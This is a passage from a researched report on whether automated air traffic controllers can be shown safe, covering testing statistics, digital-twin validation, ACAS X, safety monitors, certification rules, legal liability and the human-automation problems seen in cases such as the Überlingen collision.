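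Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because testing finds the common faults first and leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the testing time needed after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of failure-free hours starts again with each new version of the software.

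Both papers are about what testers can demonstrate, and a program may well be safe enough long before anyone can prove it by running it. The FAA allows for this by letting its panels use modelling, data from similar changes or, when there is nothing better, expert judgement. Complex changes such as new separation standards still need quantitative data.

### Simulated hours

Project Bluebird's digital twin, a simulation of the airspace over England fed with real traffic data, runs single sectors at about 50 times real speed, according to Pepper and colleagues. At that speed, 1,000 copies could simulate 3 billion flight hours in about four months. But the controller program being tested has to keep up, and one Bluebird agent had trouble planning even in real time. At normal speed, the same 1,000 copies would take 17 years.

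Butler and Finelli conceded that accelerated testing could work for systems that receive inputs slowly, and cheaper computing has since made it practical for many others. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but argued that the main doubt was now whether testers could trust the simulator and whatever decides if the program's answer was right. It is easy to check whether two simulated aircraft collided, but much harder to judge whether a diversion was sensible.

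Even a small doubt about the simulator undermines a one-in-a-billion claim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it omits a situation that occurs once in 10 million flight hours and makes the program cause an accident. That possibility alone adds an expected accident rate of 0.01 × 1 in 10 million, or one in a billion per flight hour, which is the entire target. Such a situation would arise about three times a year in the United States, but more simulation would not reveal it because the simulator leaves it out.

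### How accurate is Bluebird's twin?

Bluebird's researchers have gone further than most in trying to measure this kind of doubt. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one large claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence each needs. The large claim is that the digital twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. The smaller ones cover the recorded data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the link to the agents. The case concerns accuracy rather than safety, and the researchers do not yet claim to have proved it.

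Researchers test the digital twin's predicted paths by starting it from real positions and clearances and comparing the result with what the aircraft did. They measure the error along the track, across it and in height, both six seconds ahead and from one clearance to the next. In a week of Boeing 737-800 descents, the twin's average airspeed error was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0 for the standard performance model.

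The twin also has to vary as much as real traffic does. Each simulated 737 gets its own plausible drag and speed, drawn from a model of past flights, so two aircraft with the same clearance descend differently. The researchers compare the spread of simulated descents with that of real ones kept out of the training data. For each number of seconds after the descent begins, they compute the share of real flights and the share of simulated flights that have reached the bottom. The largest gap between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, was 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the simulated times would have to shift to match the spread of the real ones, was 32 seconds.

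Neither figure has a pass threshold. Keane and colleagues write that the right threshold probably depends on the aircraft type and the data. For now, they judge partly by whether the curves look alike.

There is a standard for judging the twin's accuracy on the trainee exercises. Trainees had run each of 31 practice exercises 32 times on the college's simulator. The researchers replayed the trainees' clearances in the twin and, every six seconds, measured how far each aircraft was from its position in the original run. Instructors had suggested that errors under 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet would hardly affect the conflicts, and the average errors in every exercise were well below both limits. This is good evidence that the twin gives agents the same exercises that trainees get, but weaker evidence about safety, because the averages could hide a few large errors and the limits are half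 the separation minimum.

All these tests compare the twin with ordinary flights. The researchers deliberately exclude emergency, military and police aircraft from the data. The model of descents is based on flights between July and September 2019. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns, and someone has to set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and airspace incursions by hand. Even complete records would miss most events that happen once in 100 million flights, because the project's data cover only a little over 20 million.

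An automated controller could also create traffic patterns that don't appear in the records. The simulator learned how aircraft behave under human controllers, who avoid certain awkward arrangements. If a program routinely produced those arrangements, the simulator would be least reliable where the program differed from people.

The researchers plan to generate rare events automatically. In tests reported in 2026, a general-purpose language model, GPT-5, turned written requests into traffic scenarios and, with feedback on its mistakes, met every benchmark for scenarios without interacting aircraft. Automatic generation would make it much easier to test many combinations of known problems, but nobody would know how often each combination occurs, so the results would reveal faults without giving an accident rate. Keane and colleagues say that operational use would require searching for ways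 the system could fail and measuring its worst errors instead of its average ones. They also suggest that a twin that can detect the limits of its data could warn an agent when the twin's predictions are no longer trustworthy. The agent could then give up control, though this would help only if somebody were ready to take over.

### Counting near misses

Losses of separation are far more common than collisions, so testers can measure their rate much sooner. To show that a program has fewer than one loss of separation per 100,000 flight hours, they would need 300,000 flight hours without any, or about 20 months in the 20-aircraft sector. If one loss of separation in 10,000 ended in a collision, the collision rate would be below one per billion flight hours.

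The calculation depends on that ratio. I invented it for illustration, and a tester would have to take it from the record of human controllers. Human losses of separation often come from a late turn or a missed climb, and somebody usually notices. A program could have far fewer losses but a much worse ratio, for instance if it confused two aircraft and sent both to the same altitude. In NASA's 2010 simulation, about a quarter of the losses followed a turn by the automated backup, a kind of failure that nobody could have predicted from controllers' records.

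The FAA recommends this sort of measure for a different purpose, which is monitoring a change after it enters service. It advises managers to track less severe events that happen often enough to count, rather than wait for the worst outcome. This is sensible for a new procedure that controllers carry out, because the rest of the system stays the same and past ratios of less severe events to the worst outcomes probably still apply.

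Failures to ensure separation are more frequent still, and Bluebird's twin can count them automatically. A rate of zero over a long trial would be strong evidence that the program plans safely in ordinary traffic. Testers would also learn a lot from a high rate, as they did from Hawk's exam. Near-miss counts are therefore good grounds for rejecting a program, but they are only part of the evidence needed to approve one.

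### How engineers validated ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, is the best precedent, because a computer worked out its decisions and regulators still approved it. Bianco argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the FAA's approval settled the question of AI in air traffic. Because of the method used to develop ACAS X, approving it was reasonable, but that approval is hard to repeat for a system that controls a whole sector.

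The designers, starting with Mykel Kochenderfer's team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described an encounter as a choice made without knowing exactly where the other aircraft is, what it will do next or how quickly the system's own pilot will respond. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to giving a command. Suppose the penalties are 10,000 and 100. If staying silent leaves a 3% chance of a near collision, its expected penalty is 300. If a command to climb cuts the chance to 0.5%, its expected penalty is 100 + 50 = 150, so climbing is better. If the chance is only 0.5% without a command, staying silent has an expected penalty of 50, which is less than the penalty for giving any command. The system therefore stays silent, which limits false alarms.

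A computer finds the best choice for every situation by working backwards, a technique called dynamic programming. It begins at the moment the aircraft pass, when the outcome is known. It then steps back one second and scores each command by averaging over the situations that could follow, assuming the best choice in each. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the encounter, producing a fixed table of scores. In flight, ACAS X estimates its situation, looks up the nearest entries, interpolates between them and gives the command with the best score.

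Optimisation is a better description of this than Bianco's term, machine learning, because the designers supplied the model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The table does not change once it is on board. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists all the outputs the system can give an airliner, which are 16 vertical commands, such as not climbing faster than 2,000 feet a minute, and no command.

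ACAS X acts only when two aircraft are already in danger, so the millions of simulated near misses that MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) reports could leave out the billions of uneventful flight hours between them. The right measure for such a system is the chance that it fails when needed, and 3 million encounters without a failure would put that chance below one in a million. The system does not need to be nearly that reliable to make flying much safer. If a dangerous encounter arose once in 100,000 flight hours and the system prevented 99% of the collisions, one collision in 10 million hours would remain.

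An automated controller works continuously, so its failures are counted per hour. International procedures require controllers to separate aircraft as if they carried no collision-avoidance equipment, which makes it hard to justify a looser safety target by relying on ACAS X to catch most of the automated controller's mistakes.

Researchers also proved some properties of ACAS X mathematically, using a program called KeYmaera X that checks proofs about moving objects. They surrounded each aircraft with an imaginary puck-shaped zone and modelled the encounter in a vertical slice containing both aircraft. Under a given command, an aircraft's path is a series of parabolas and straight lines, so they could define exactly the positions from which the zones can never touch. When they compared this safe region with a version of the real table, some of the table's advice conflicted with the theorem.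 That early proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes a way to derive the safe region automatically. Proofs from 2021 let the other aircraft change course, whereas earlier ones restricted its manoeuvres.

All of this was possible only because the task was narrow. About five numbers describe an encounter, including the height difference and the time left. With 10 possible values for each, there are 100,000 situations to score. Twenty aircraft in a sector, each with a position, height, speed and heading, need about 100 numbers, which at 10 values each make $10^{100}$ situations, too many for any computer to score. Even for ACAS X, the standards took most of a decade to develop and were not ready until 2018.

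### A simple monitor around a complex program

Engineers may not need to prove anything about the complex automated controller if a much simpler program, called a monitor, blocks its unsafe clearances. Then only the monitor needs a proof. NASA researchers Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is tractable only if engineers design the system for it from the start, with few interacting parts. A monitor fits that description.

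A monitor can safely block a clearance only if the aircraft are safe without it. Suppose the current clearances ensure separation for every aircraft until it leaves the sector. The monitor accepts a new clearance only if this would still be true afterwards. If it rejects one, the current clearances stay in force and still ensure separation. A sector that starts out safe therefore stays safe, whatever the complex program proposes.

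The proof would assume that crews obey their clearances, the tracking data are right, and winds stay within certain limits. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of a system and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. An aircraft that loses cabin pressure and dives through several occupied levels immediately breaks the assumptions. The monitor also uses the same tracking data as the program it checks, so neither would protect an aircraft missing from those data, as American 77 was in 2001.

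A monitor would still be worth having because it could rule out collisions caused by bad clearances in normal conditions. That includes collisions from a machine's strangest mistakes, such as sending two aircraft to the same altitude. But the monitor would reduce the sector's capacity.

Adding a second full program, written by a different team, is a limited safeguard because both programs can fail together. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams' programs did so more often than chance would suggest, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of failures were shared, both would fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate.

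### Releasing it gradually

A provider could start with one quiet sector at night and expand as the record grew. This would test the program with real traffic and real pilots, which no simulator has, and limit the harm from an early failure. However, each stage proves little. By the formula for clean records, a program that has run for a year without a failure has only a 95% chance of running another 19 days without one. Confidence grows much faster if testers have other good reasons to trust the program, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and not from the record.

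A safety record from one sector may not apply to another either. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on where it runs, and a good year over the North Sea would be little evidence of how it would handle summer storms over Kansas. A supervising controller could catch the early mistakes, which would make the trial safer and give testers failures to count. But the record would then measure the program and the controller together, and it would not show how the program performs without supervision.

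In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini proposed accepting a less demanding safety target at first, and being open that this is a social and political decision about risk. That seems more honest than claiming a one-in-a-billion failure rate on evidence that cannot support it. Passengers would be hard to persuade, though, because they already have a very safe system.

### Nobody proved the controllers safe

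Supporters of automation can fairly object that people have never met this standard. A controller who handled ten aircraft at a time, four hours a day, 220 days a year for 25 years would accumulate 220,000 flight hours. Even an accident-free career would show only that the controller's accident rate was below about one in 73,000 flight hours. Providers license controllers much sooner, after exams and supervised practice.

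The combined record of all controllers is much longer, but it does not reach the target either. Suppose airliners under American control had collided in the air once in 20 years, or about 680 million flight hours. The best estimate of the rate would be 1.5 collisions per billion hours, and the true rate could be as high as 7. It would therefore be unreasonable to require a program to prove a rate of one collision per billion hours by testing alone. Aviation already accepts other software without such proof. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard for airborne software, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

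There are still two good reasons to hold a program to a higher standard than a new controller. Copies of a program share every fault, so one unusual input could affect all of them, whereas one controller's misjudgement in Denver usually doesn't make the same mistake more likely in Atlanta. A new program also has no track record, while a new controller works in much the same way as the people who produced the current system's decades of results.

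Littlewood and Strigini say a moderately dependable machine could reduce risk in robotic surgery, because surgery done by people fails quite often. Air traffic control, by contrast, has so few accidents that even showing a program to be as safe as people would take hundreds of millions of flight hours. A fairer test would compare the program with qualified controllers, in the same sectors and traffic, on events that happen often enough to measure, such as losses of separation and failures to ensure it. A program that did at least as well would have met the human standard, and its developers could then concentrate on the faults that all its copies share.

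## Certification and legal responsibility

Before an automated controller can enter service, an authority has to accept the evidence that it is safe, and someone has to be legally responsible if it causes a collision. Several bodies share these roles, under laws that nearly always assume a person issues the clearances.

### Who approves what

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the standards that countries base their aviation rules on, but it does not approve equipment or issue licenses. Each member state puts the standards into its own law and must tell ICAO where its rules differ. For example, the FAA derives its safety management policy from an annex to the treaty that founded ICAO.

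In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees it. Its Air Traffic Organization provides the service, and a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, supervises it. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, report that some experts see a potential conflict of interest in this. The FAA typically helps develop ground computers and radars and then certifies them itself, whereas companies design aircraft equipment and the FAA only judges it. An automated controller built for the FAA would therefore need no outside regulator's consent. The oversight office could still be strict, but the FAA would be judging a system it had paid for. It put SMART into use three months after signing the contract.

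The European Union separates the two roles. National authorities supervise the providers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts common rules and, since a 2023 reform, has certified some ground equipment. Before then, manufacturers and providers mostly declared their own equipment compliant.

| What needs approval | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The FAA's oversight office supervises the Air Traffic Organization | A national authority certifies it under Regulation 2017/373 |
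| Equipment used to separate aircraft or talk to pilots | The FAA tests and certifies it for its own use | EASA certifies it under Regulation 2023/1768 |
| Radars and navigation aids | As above | An approved maker declares that the design complies |
| Most other ground equipment | As above | The provider or an approved maker signs a statement of compliance |
| Controllers | The oversight office issues a credential, and each facility certifies people on its own positions | A national authority licenses them under Regulation 2015/340 |

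A program that keeps aircraft apart would need an EASA certificate. Even if it had one, a provider could not let it control a sector alone, because Article 3 of Regulation 2015/340 allows only licensed controllers to provide air traffic control. EASA says its work on AI affects several regulations, including this one and the rules on providers and ground equipment.

### How engineers assure ordinary software

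Design assurance is evidence that developers specified, built and checked software with a rigour matched to the harm its failure could cause. The main standard for ground systems is DO-278A, known in Europe as ED-109A. Developers assess what could happen if the software failed, and its assurance level depends on the result.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure, in the usual pairing | What the tests must exercise |
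|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophic | Every condition in the code, showing that each can change the outcome alone |
| 2 | Hazardous | Every branch, in both directions |
| 3 | Major | Every line |
| 4 and 5 | Lesser effects | The requirements only |
| 6 | None | Nothing |

The software's assurance level depends partly on whether a person can catch its mistakes. Software that advises a controller may get a middle level, because the controller might notice a conflict the software missed. Without the controller, an error in the same calculation could by itself cause a fatal collision, which would put the software at level 1.

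Software that reports conflicts might be required to flag any two aircraft that will pass less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally while less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The programmers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which lines implement which requirement.

Testers then write tests from the requirements, without relying on the code. Three tests are enough for the final decision. Two aircraft passing 4.1 miles apart at the same height should produce a report. Two passing 5.7 miles apart at the same height should not, and neither should two passing 4.1 miles apart with a height difference of 1,000 feet. Comparing the results shows that the distance condition and the height condition can each change the decision alone, as level 1 requires.

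A tool records which lines of code run during testing. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does something nobody asked for, such as skipping aircraft with no flight plan. Tracing each requirement to the code should reveal any that nobody implemented. In 2023, an unimplemented requirement let duplicate waypoint names stop the UK's flight planning system.

### Why a neural network does not fit

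Now suppose the team trains a neural network to do the same job. The team collects a million examples of aircraft pairs, each labelled "conflict" or "no conflict", and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A small network with four inputs (the relative position and velocity in the earlier crossing example), two layers of 50 units and one output would have 2,851 adjustable numbers.

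None of those numbers stands for 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet, so the team cannot trace them to the requirement. The code that runs the network is a few lines of arithmetic, and one test would probably run all of it, so the coverage tool would report full coverage even if the network were untrained. If the network missed conflicts between slow turboprops and fast jets, nobody could find a faulty line of code to fix. The team would have to retrain the network, which would change most of the 2,851 numbers and make the earlier test results out of date.

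American and European engineers agree with this diagnosis. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts software that people design for other people to read with a design that a machine develops from data. Corrigan and colleagues note that the FAA's assurance process also expects "repeatable and deterministic results". A network that no longer learns mostly meets this expectation, because it gives the same answer to the same input, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

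Mathematical proof can sometimes replace tracing. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues examined networks of 300 units that imitated a drone version of ACAS X. They proved that some properties held for every input within a given range, and found inputs that violated another. But each network had only five inputs and did the same narrow task as ACAS X.

The difficulty applies to learned programs, but not all automated controllers are learned. Hawk is a set of explicit rules, so its developers could write the rules down as requirements and trace the code to them. Falcon's search code is traceable too, though specifying in advance what counts as a good plan would be harder.

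### New rules for machine learning

EASA has gone furthest in drafting replacement rules. Its AI roadmap of May 2023 sorts systems into levels 0 to 3, which differ from SESAR's levels with the same numbers. EASA's level 3 covers systems that may operate with little or no human intervention in real time, so it would include a program running a sector alone. EASA published guidance on levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it released a draft that it says adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs built on explicit rules and logic, which may include Hawk).

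This guidance is a step towards binding rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) did not list the second proposal when it described its recent AI work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

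EASA's approach replaces much of the tracing with evidence about data and performance. For the conflict network, the team would define the speeds, heights and traffic it must handle, and show that the training data cover them, including slow turboprops near fast jets. It would then measure errors on data the network had never seen, check that small changes in the inputs do not reverse its answer, and keep monitoring the network in service. EASA wants more evidence where the risk is higher, and suggests that tools may need no separate approval if something independent fully checks their output. This is encouraging for designs with a monitor, although a monitor that checks only separation would not fully check the output.

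SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They formed a joint committee in 2019, and an early ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

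The first edition would not cover an automated controller anyway. It applies only to programs that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. It also covers nothing stricter than assurance level 3, and a program whose failure could kill people would need level 1. Reinforcement learning is left for a later edition, and the committee's report on it is due in mid-2027.

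A monitor could help with the limit on assurance levels. Guidance for aircraft systems lets designers build one part to a lower level if an independent part, built to the highest level, can prevent the accident. A provider might therefore propose a learned planner at level 3 with a conventional monitor at level 1. It is unclear whether regulators would accept this for a whole sector, because the monitor could not catch every dangerous plan.

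The FAA has published plans but no comparable proposal for ground systems. According to Corrigan and colleagues, a 2022 research plan concluded that the agency would probably have to expand its methods for assuring and testing software. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI in small steps, starting where the risks are lower, and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use. Corrigan and colleagues think the FAA already has the legal powers it needs but doubt that it employs enough AI specialists to use them well.

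HUCAN, a SESAR project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tried to bring certification into the design stage. It cost just under €1 million, according to SESAR's *HUCAN*. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe its two proposals in *HUCAN*. The first is a seven-step assessment that designers repeat as they revise a system. They list the disturbances the system could meet, build critical scenarios from them, judge the results for safety, security, liability and other concerns, and then change the design. The second is a set of guidelines comparing SESAR's research process with EASA's guidance, so that researchers can start collecting the evidence that regulators will later want.

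The regulators, developers and researchers who reviewed the proposals liked them, but developers found the process hard to apply and asked for practical instructions. None of the toolbox's 15 methods deals with learning assurance, the part of EASA's guidance that replaces tracing. HUCAN therefore organises the work around the central problem but does not solve it. Lanzi and colleagues also warn against extending rules written for supervised learning to generative AI and reinforcement learning, since generative models can invent facts and reinforcement learning agents can develop unexpected behaviour.

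### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Air traffic control equipment is not in that class, even after the amendment of July 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by EU laws the Act lists. The aviation regulation is on that list, but only for drones and their engines, parts and remote controls, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A system can also be high-risk because of its use in critical infrastructure, which the Act lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not air traffic. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed neither entry.

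The Act affects air traffic control indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The original article covered rules for air traffic providers and their equipment. The 2026 amendment extended the duty to rules in several other areas, including the licensing and training of controllers, and made Article 108 apply from 27 July. The lawmakers call the extension a technical correction and leave aviation authorities in charge.

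A company that makes software for separating aircraft therefore does not have to meet the high-risk requirements today. It will have to meet whatever version of them the Commission writes into aviation law. EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response to the high-risk requirements.

One of those requirements, Article 14 of the Act, is human oversight, including the ability to override or stop a system. If the Commission copied this strictly, a sector with nobody on duty could not comply. The Commission has some room, though, because its duty is to take the requirements into account, and Article 14 itself ties the degree of oversight to a system's risk and autonomy.

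Some of the Act's other provisions do apply directly. A program that talks to pilots must make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. A tool that evaluates controllers' performance would be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring workers.

### Could a machine hold a licence?

Regulators license a controller on evidence of how that person performs, but they approve a machine's design mostly on evidence of how its makers built and tested it, and that approval covers every copy.

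In Europe, a trainee must be at least 18 and pass initial training to get a student licence. The trainee then controls live traffic under an instructor's supervision and is assessed for a "unit endorsement", which names the sectors or positions the controller may work. ICAO's standard for a full licence includes at least three months of supervised control. To keep the endorsement, a controller must work a minimum number of hours and pass another assessment at least every three years. Medical certificates last two years for controllers under 40 and one year for those 40 or over. The licensing authority can suspend or revoke a licence.

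Project Bluebird has already used the trainees' exam, which raises the question of whether a program could go through the whole process. A program could easily accumulate the hours. A trainee who handles ten aircraft at a time for four hours a day gains about 2,400 flight hours in three months. A program working around the clock in a sector that always held 20 aircraft would gain as many in five days.

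But 2,400 hours provide very little evidence about rare accidents. They are enough for a person because examiners already know a great deal about people. A trainee who has never handled a report of smoke in a cockpit still knows that fire is dangerous and that a frightened pilot may misunderstand an instruction. Examiners cannot assume that a program knows this, so passing the same test is weaker evidence that it can handle rare emergencies.

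An examiner could question a general-purpose AI model about a situation that nobody had programmed, as an instructor questions a trainee controller. This would show more than a test of fixed rules, but the model would still have to make good decisions at the speed of live traffic.

An update can change a program's behaviour overnight, so a licence would have to cover only one version. Suspending a controller leaves a provider short-staffed for some shifts, but suspending a program could close every sector that used it, so regulators would be under great pressure not to act on a doubt. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

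Parts of the licensing system are still worth copying. A regulator could approve the program's design and then require a supervised period in each sector, regular reassessment and a new check after every update. These steps would add evidence from real operations but would not replace design assurance.

### Who pays after a collision

If a program cleared one airliner through another's altitude and they collided, the families of passengers on international journeys would normally claim from the airline. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay proven damages up to about $200,000 per passenger, whoever was at fault. It can avoid paying more by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party alone was to blame. The airline can also recover money from whoever caused the accident, so the dispute soon involves the air traffic control provider, the software's maker and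 the state.

In the United States, the federal government provides air traffic control. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government when a federal employee's negligence causes harm, and courts have applied the act to controllers since the 1950s. In December 2025 the government admitted liability for the Washington collision, citing failures by the Army crew and the tower controller.

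If no controller issued the clearance that led to a crash, victims' families suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act would have to find another negligent government employee, such as an engineer who ignored a failed test. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the Act does not allow claims without fault. The Act also exempts discretionary decisions based on policy, and in *Varig Airlines* (1984) the Court used that exemption to block claims over how the FAA had checked airliner designs. A court might treat the choice of how much to test an automated controller in the same way. Automation could therefore make the government less likely to pay for a kind of mistake that it often pays for now.

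Claims against the maker could also fail. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability if they followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. Lower courts disagree about whether this protection covers suppliers of civilian equipment. If it does, a program built to the FAA's specifications could cause a collision for which neither the government nor the maker had to pay. Congress could prevent this by making the government liable for the program's errors as if a controller had made them.

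Europe's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. It treats software as a product, and victims need not prove negligence if a defect caused the harm. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court may presume one. Victims must still show that a defect was at least likely, and a clearance that turned out badly because of an unforecast wind might not meet that test. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

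A state may be liable for air traffic control even when it does not run the service. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, while the Swiss provider Skyguide was controlling them. A German court held in 2006 that Germany was liable to one of the airlines, because controlling German airspace was a task of the state and Germany had never validly delegated it to Switzerland. By the same reasoning, a state could remain responsible for a sector run by a foreign company's software. A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including three managers, of negligent homicide. People who decide how a sector operates could still be prosecuted if software replaced the controller.

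SESAR advises designers to deal with liability from the start. They could record every clearance, the data behind it and the exact version of the program. Otherwise, nobody could tell a software fault from bad radar data or a crew that did not comply. A record would not settle who should be responsible when a program worked as designed but still produced a bad decision. EASA includes who "remains responsible for the decision" in its list of questions for regulators to ask about advanced automation, but does not answer it.

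### Is regulation the main barrier?

Some engineers see slow approval as a major obstacle. In *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues write that AI advances within months while aviation certification takes years. Their paper is mainly about drones, though two of them work for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider. The slow progress of the machine-learning standard supports their complaint. After seven years of work, the first edition is still unfinished, and it will exclude the systems that matter most for automating air traffic control.

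Others reply that the rules only reflect a lack of evidence. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that calling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding of it. Bolck and colleagues partly agree and want better test facilities so that developers can produce evidence faster.

The evidence so far suggests that certification rules are not the main obstacle to full automation. Hawk and Falcon did not use machine learning to choose clearances, so rules on machine learning did not hold them back, yet both failed a beginners' exam in 2025. NASA's 2010 simulation did not need a regulator's approval, and it still had far too many losses of separation. In the United States, the FAA could approve its own system under existing powers, but it has not proposed one that issues clearances without a controller. No provider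 has published a safety case for running a busy sector without people.

Yet the rules also determine which evidence counts. A network with an excellent record in trials could still fail an assurance process built on tracing, and a law that allows only licensed people to control traffic would exclude it whatever its safety record. Developers are also reluctant to pay for very large trials because they cannot know whether a regulator will accept the results under future rules. Changing these rules will take years, so regulators have good reason to start before a program is ready.

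## Dividing the work between people and machines

Because full automation of a busy sector is still a long way off, most plans for the coming decades keep a person on duty, usually to handle exceptions while the machine handles routine traffic. This division seems sensible because most flights need little attention, computers do not get tired, and people may be better at unusual situations.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automating only part of a job often works badly in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But after about half an hour, people cannot keep paying close attention to a display on which little happens. Taking over also requires skill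 and an up-to-date picture of the situation, which people get by doing the work. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice because the machine has been doing the work.

Suppose a machine handled 99.9% of the flights in a sector with 500 flights a day. It would leave one flight for a controller to handle every two days, and a controller who worked the sector for 4 hours out of every 24 would get one about every 12 working days. If the machine left a tenth as many flights, the same controller would get one about every 120 working days, or twice a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

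### Out of the loop

People who have been watching a machine do a job are slow or clumsy when they have to take it over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Complacency, loss of situational awareness and loss of skill all contribute.

Complacency means checking a machine less than one should, usually because it has been right so far. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simple simulated aircraft while an automatic monitor checked for engine faults and sometimes missed one. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability stayed the same, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People whose only job was to watch for faults did well either way, so the problem mainly affects people with other work to do, as controllers have. Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that experienced controllers were better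 at spotting a particular conflict unaided than with a detection tool that failed to flag it.

Situational awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A controller who has lost it may see two aircraft on the screen without realising that one is about to climb through the other's altitude. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with a computer adviser that later failed. Those who had left the decisions to the computer understood the situation less well than those who had decided for themselves, and took longer to decide once the computer failed.

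Skill loss is the decline of an ability through disuse, and some of the clearest figures on it come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22% of those they did without the tool afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. The National Research Council panel expected controllers' skills to fade too, but said in 1998 that the size of the decline was not well known. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst note in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024) that controllers reported losing skill during the pandemic, when traffic was very light.

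The panel linked these effects to safety through the margin between the time available to recover from a failure and the time a controller needs. More automation can shrink that margin because it lets in denser traffic, which leaves less time, and makes the controller slower. Suppose an automated system fails two minutes before a predicted loss of separation. If a typical controller needs 50 seconds to understand the traffic and get a clearance to a crew, the 70-second margin looks comfortable. But if one controller in twenty needs 150 seconds, one failure in twenty ends in a loss of separation. The panel warned policymakers that models based on median response times can lead to very different conclusions from models based on the longest ones.

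### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A person and a machine can also interfere with each other when both are working properly. The best-known case is the Überlingen collision, which Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described in a 2004 report.

A Russian Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Skyguide's centre in Zurich was controlling both. One of the two controllers on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice managers had long tolerated. The other was working at two screens on different radio frequencies. The visual conflict alert and the main telephone system were off for maintenance, and the backup line was faulty.

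| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:30 | The Tupolev's crew calls Zurich at 36,000 feet. The 757 has just levelled off at the same height. |
| 23:33 | A conflict alert warns a controller at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe, who tries repeatedly to phone Zurich and cannot get through. The Zurich controller is busy with a late arrival for another airport. |
| 23:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews that there is traffic nearby. |
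| 23:34:49 | The Zurich controller sees the danger and tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
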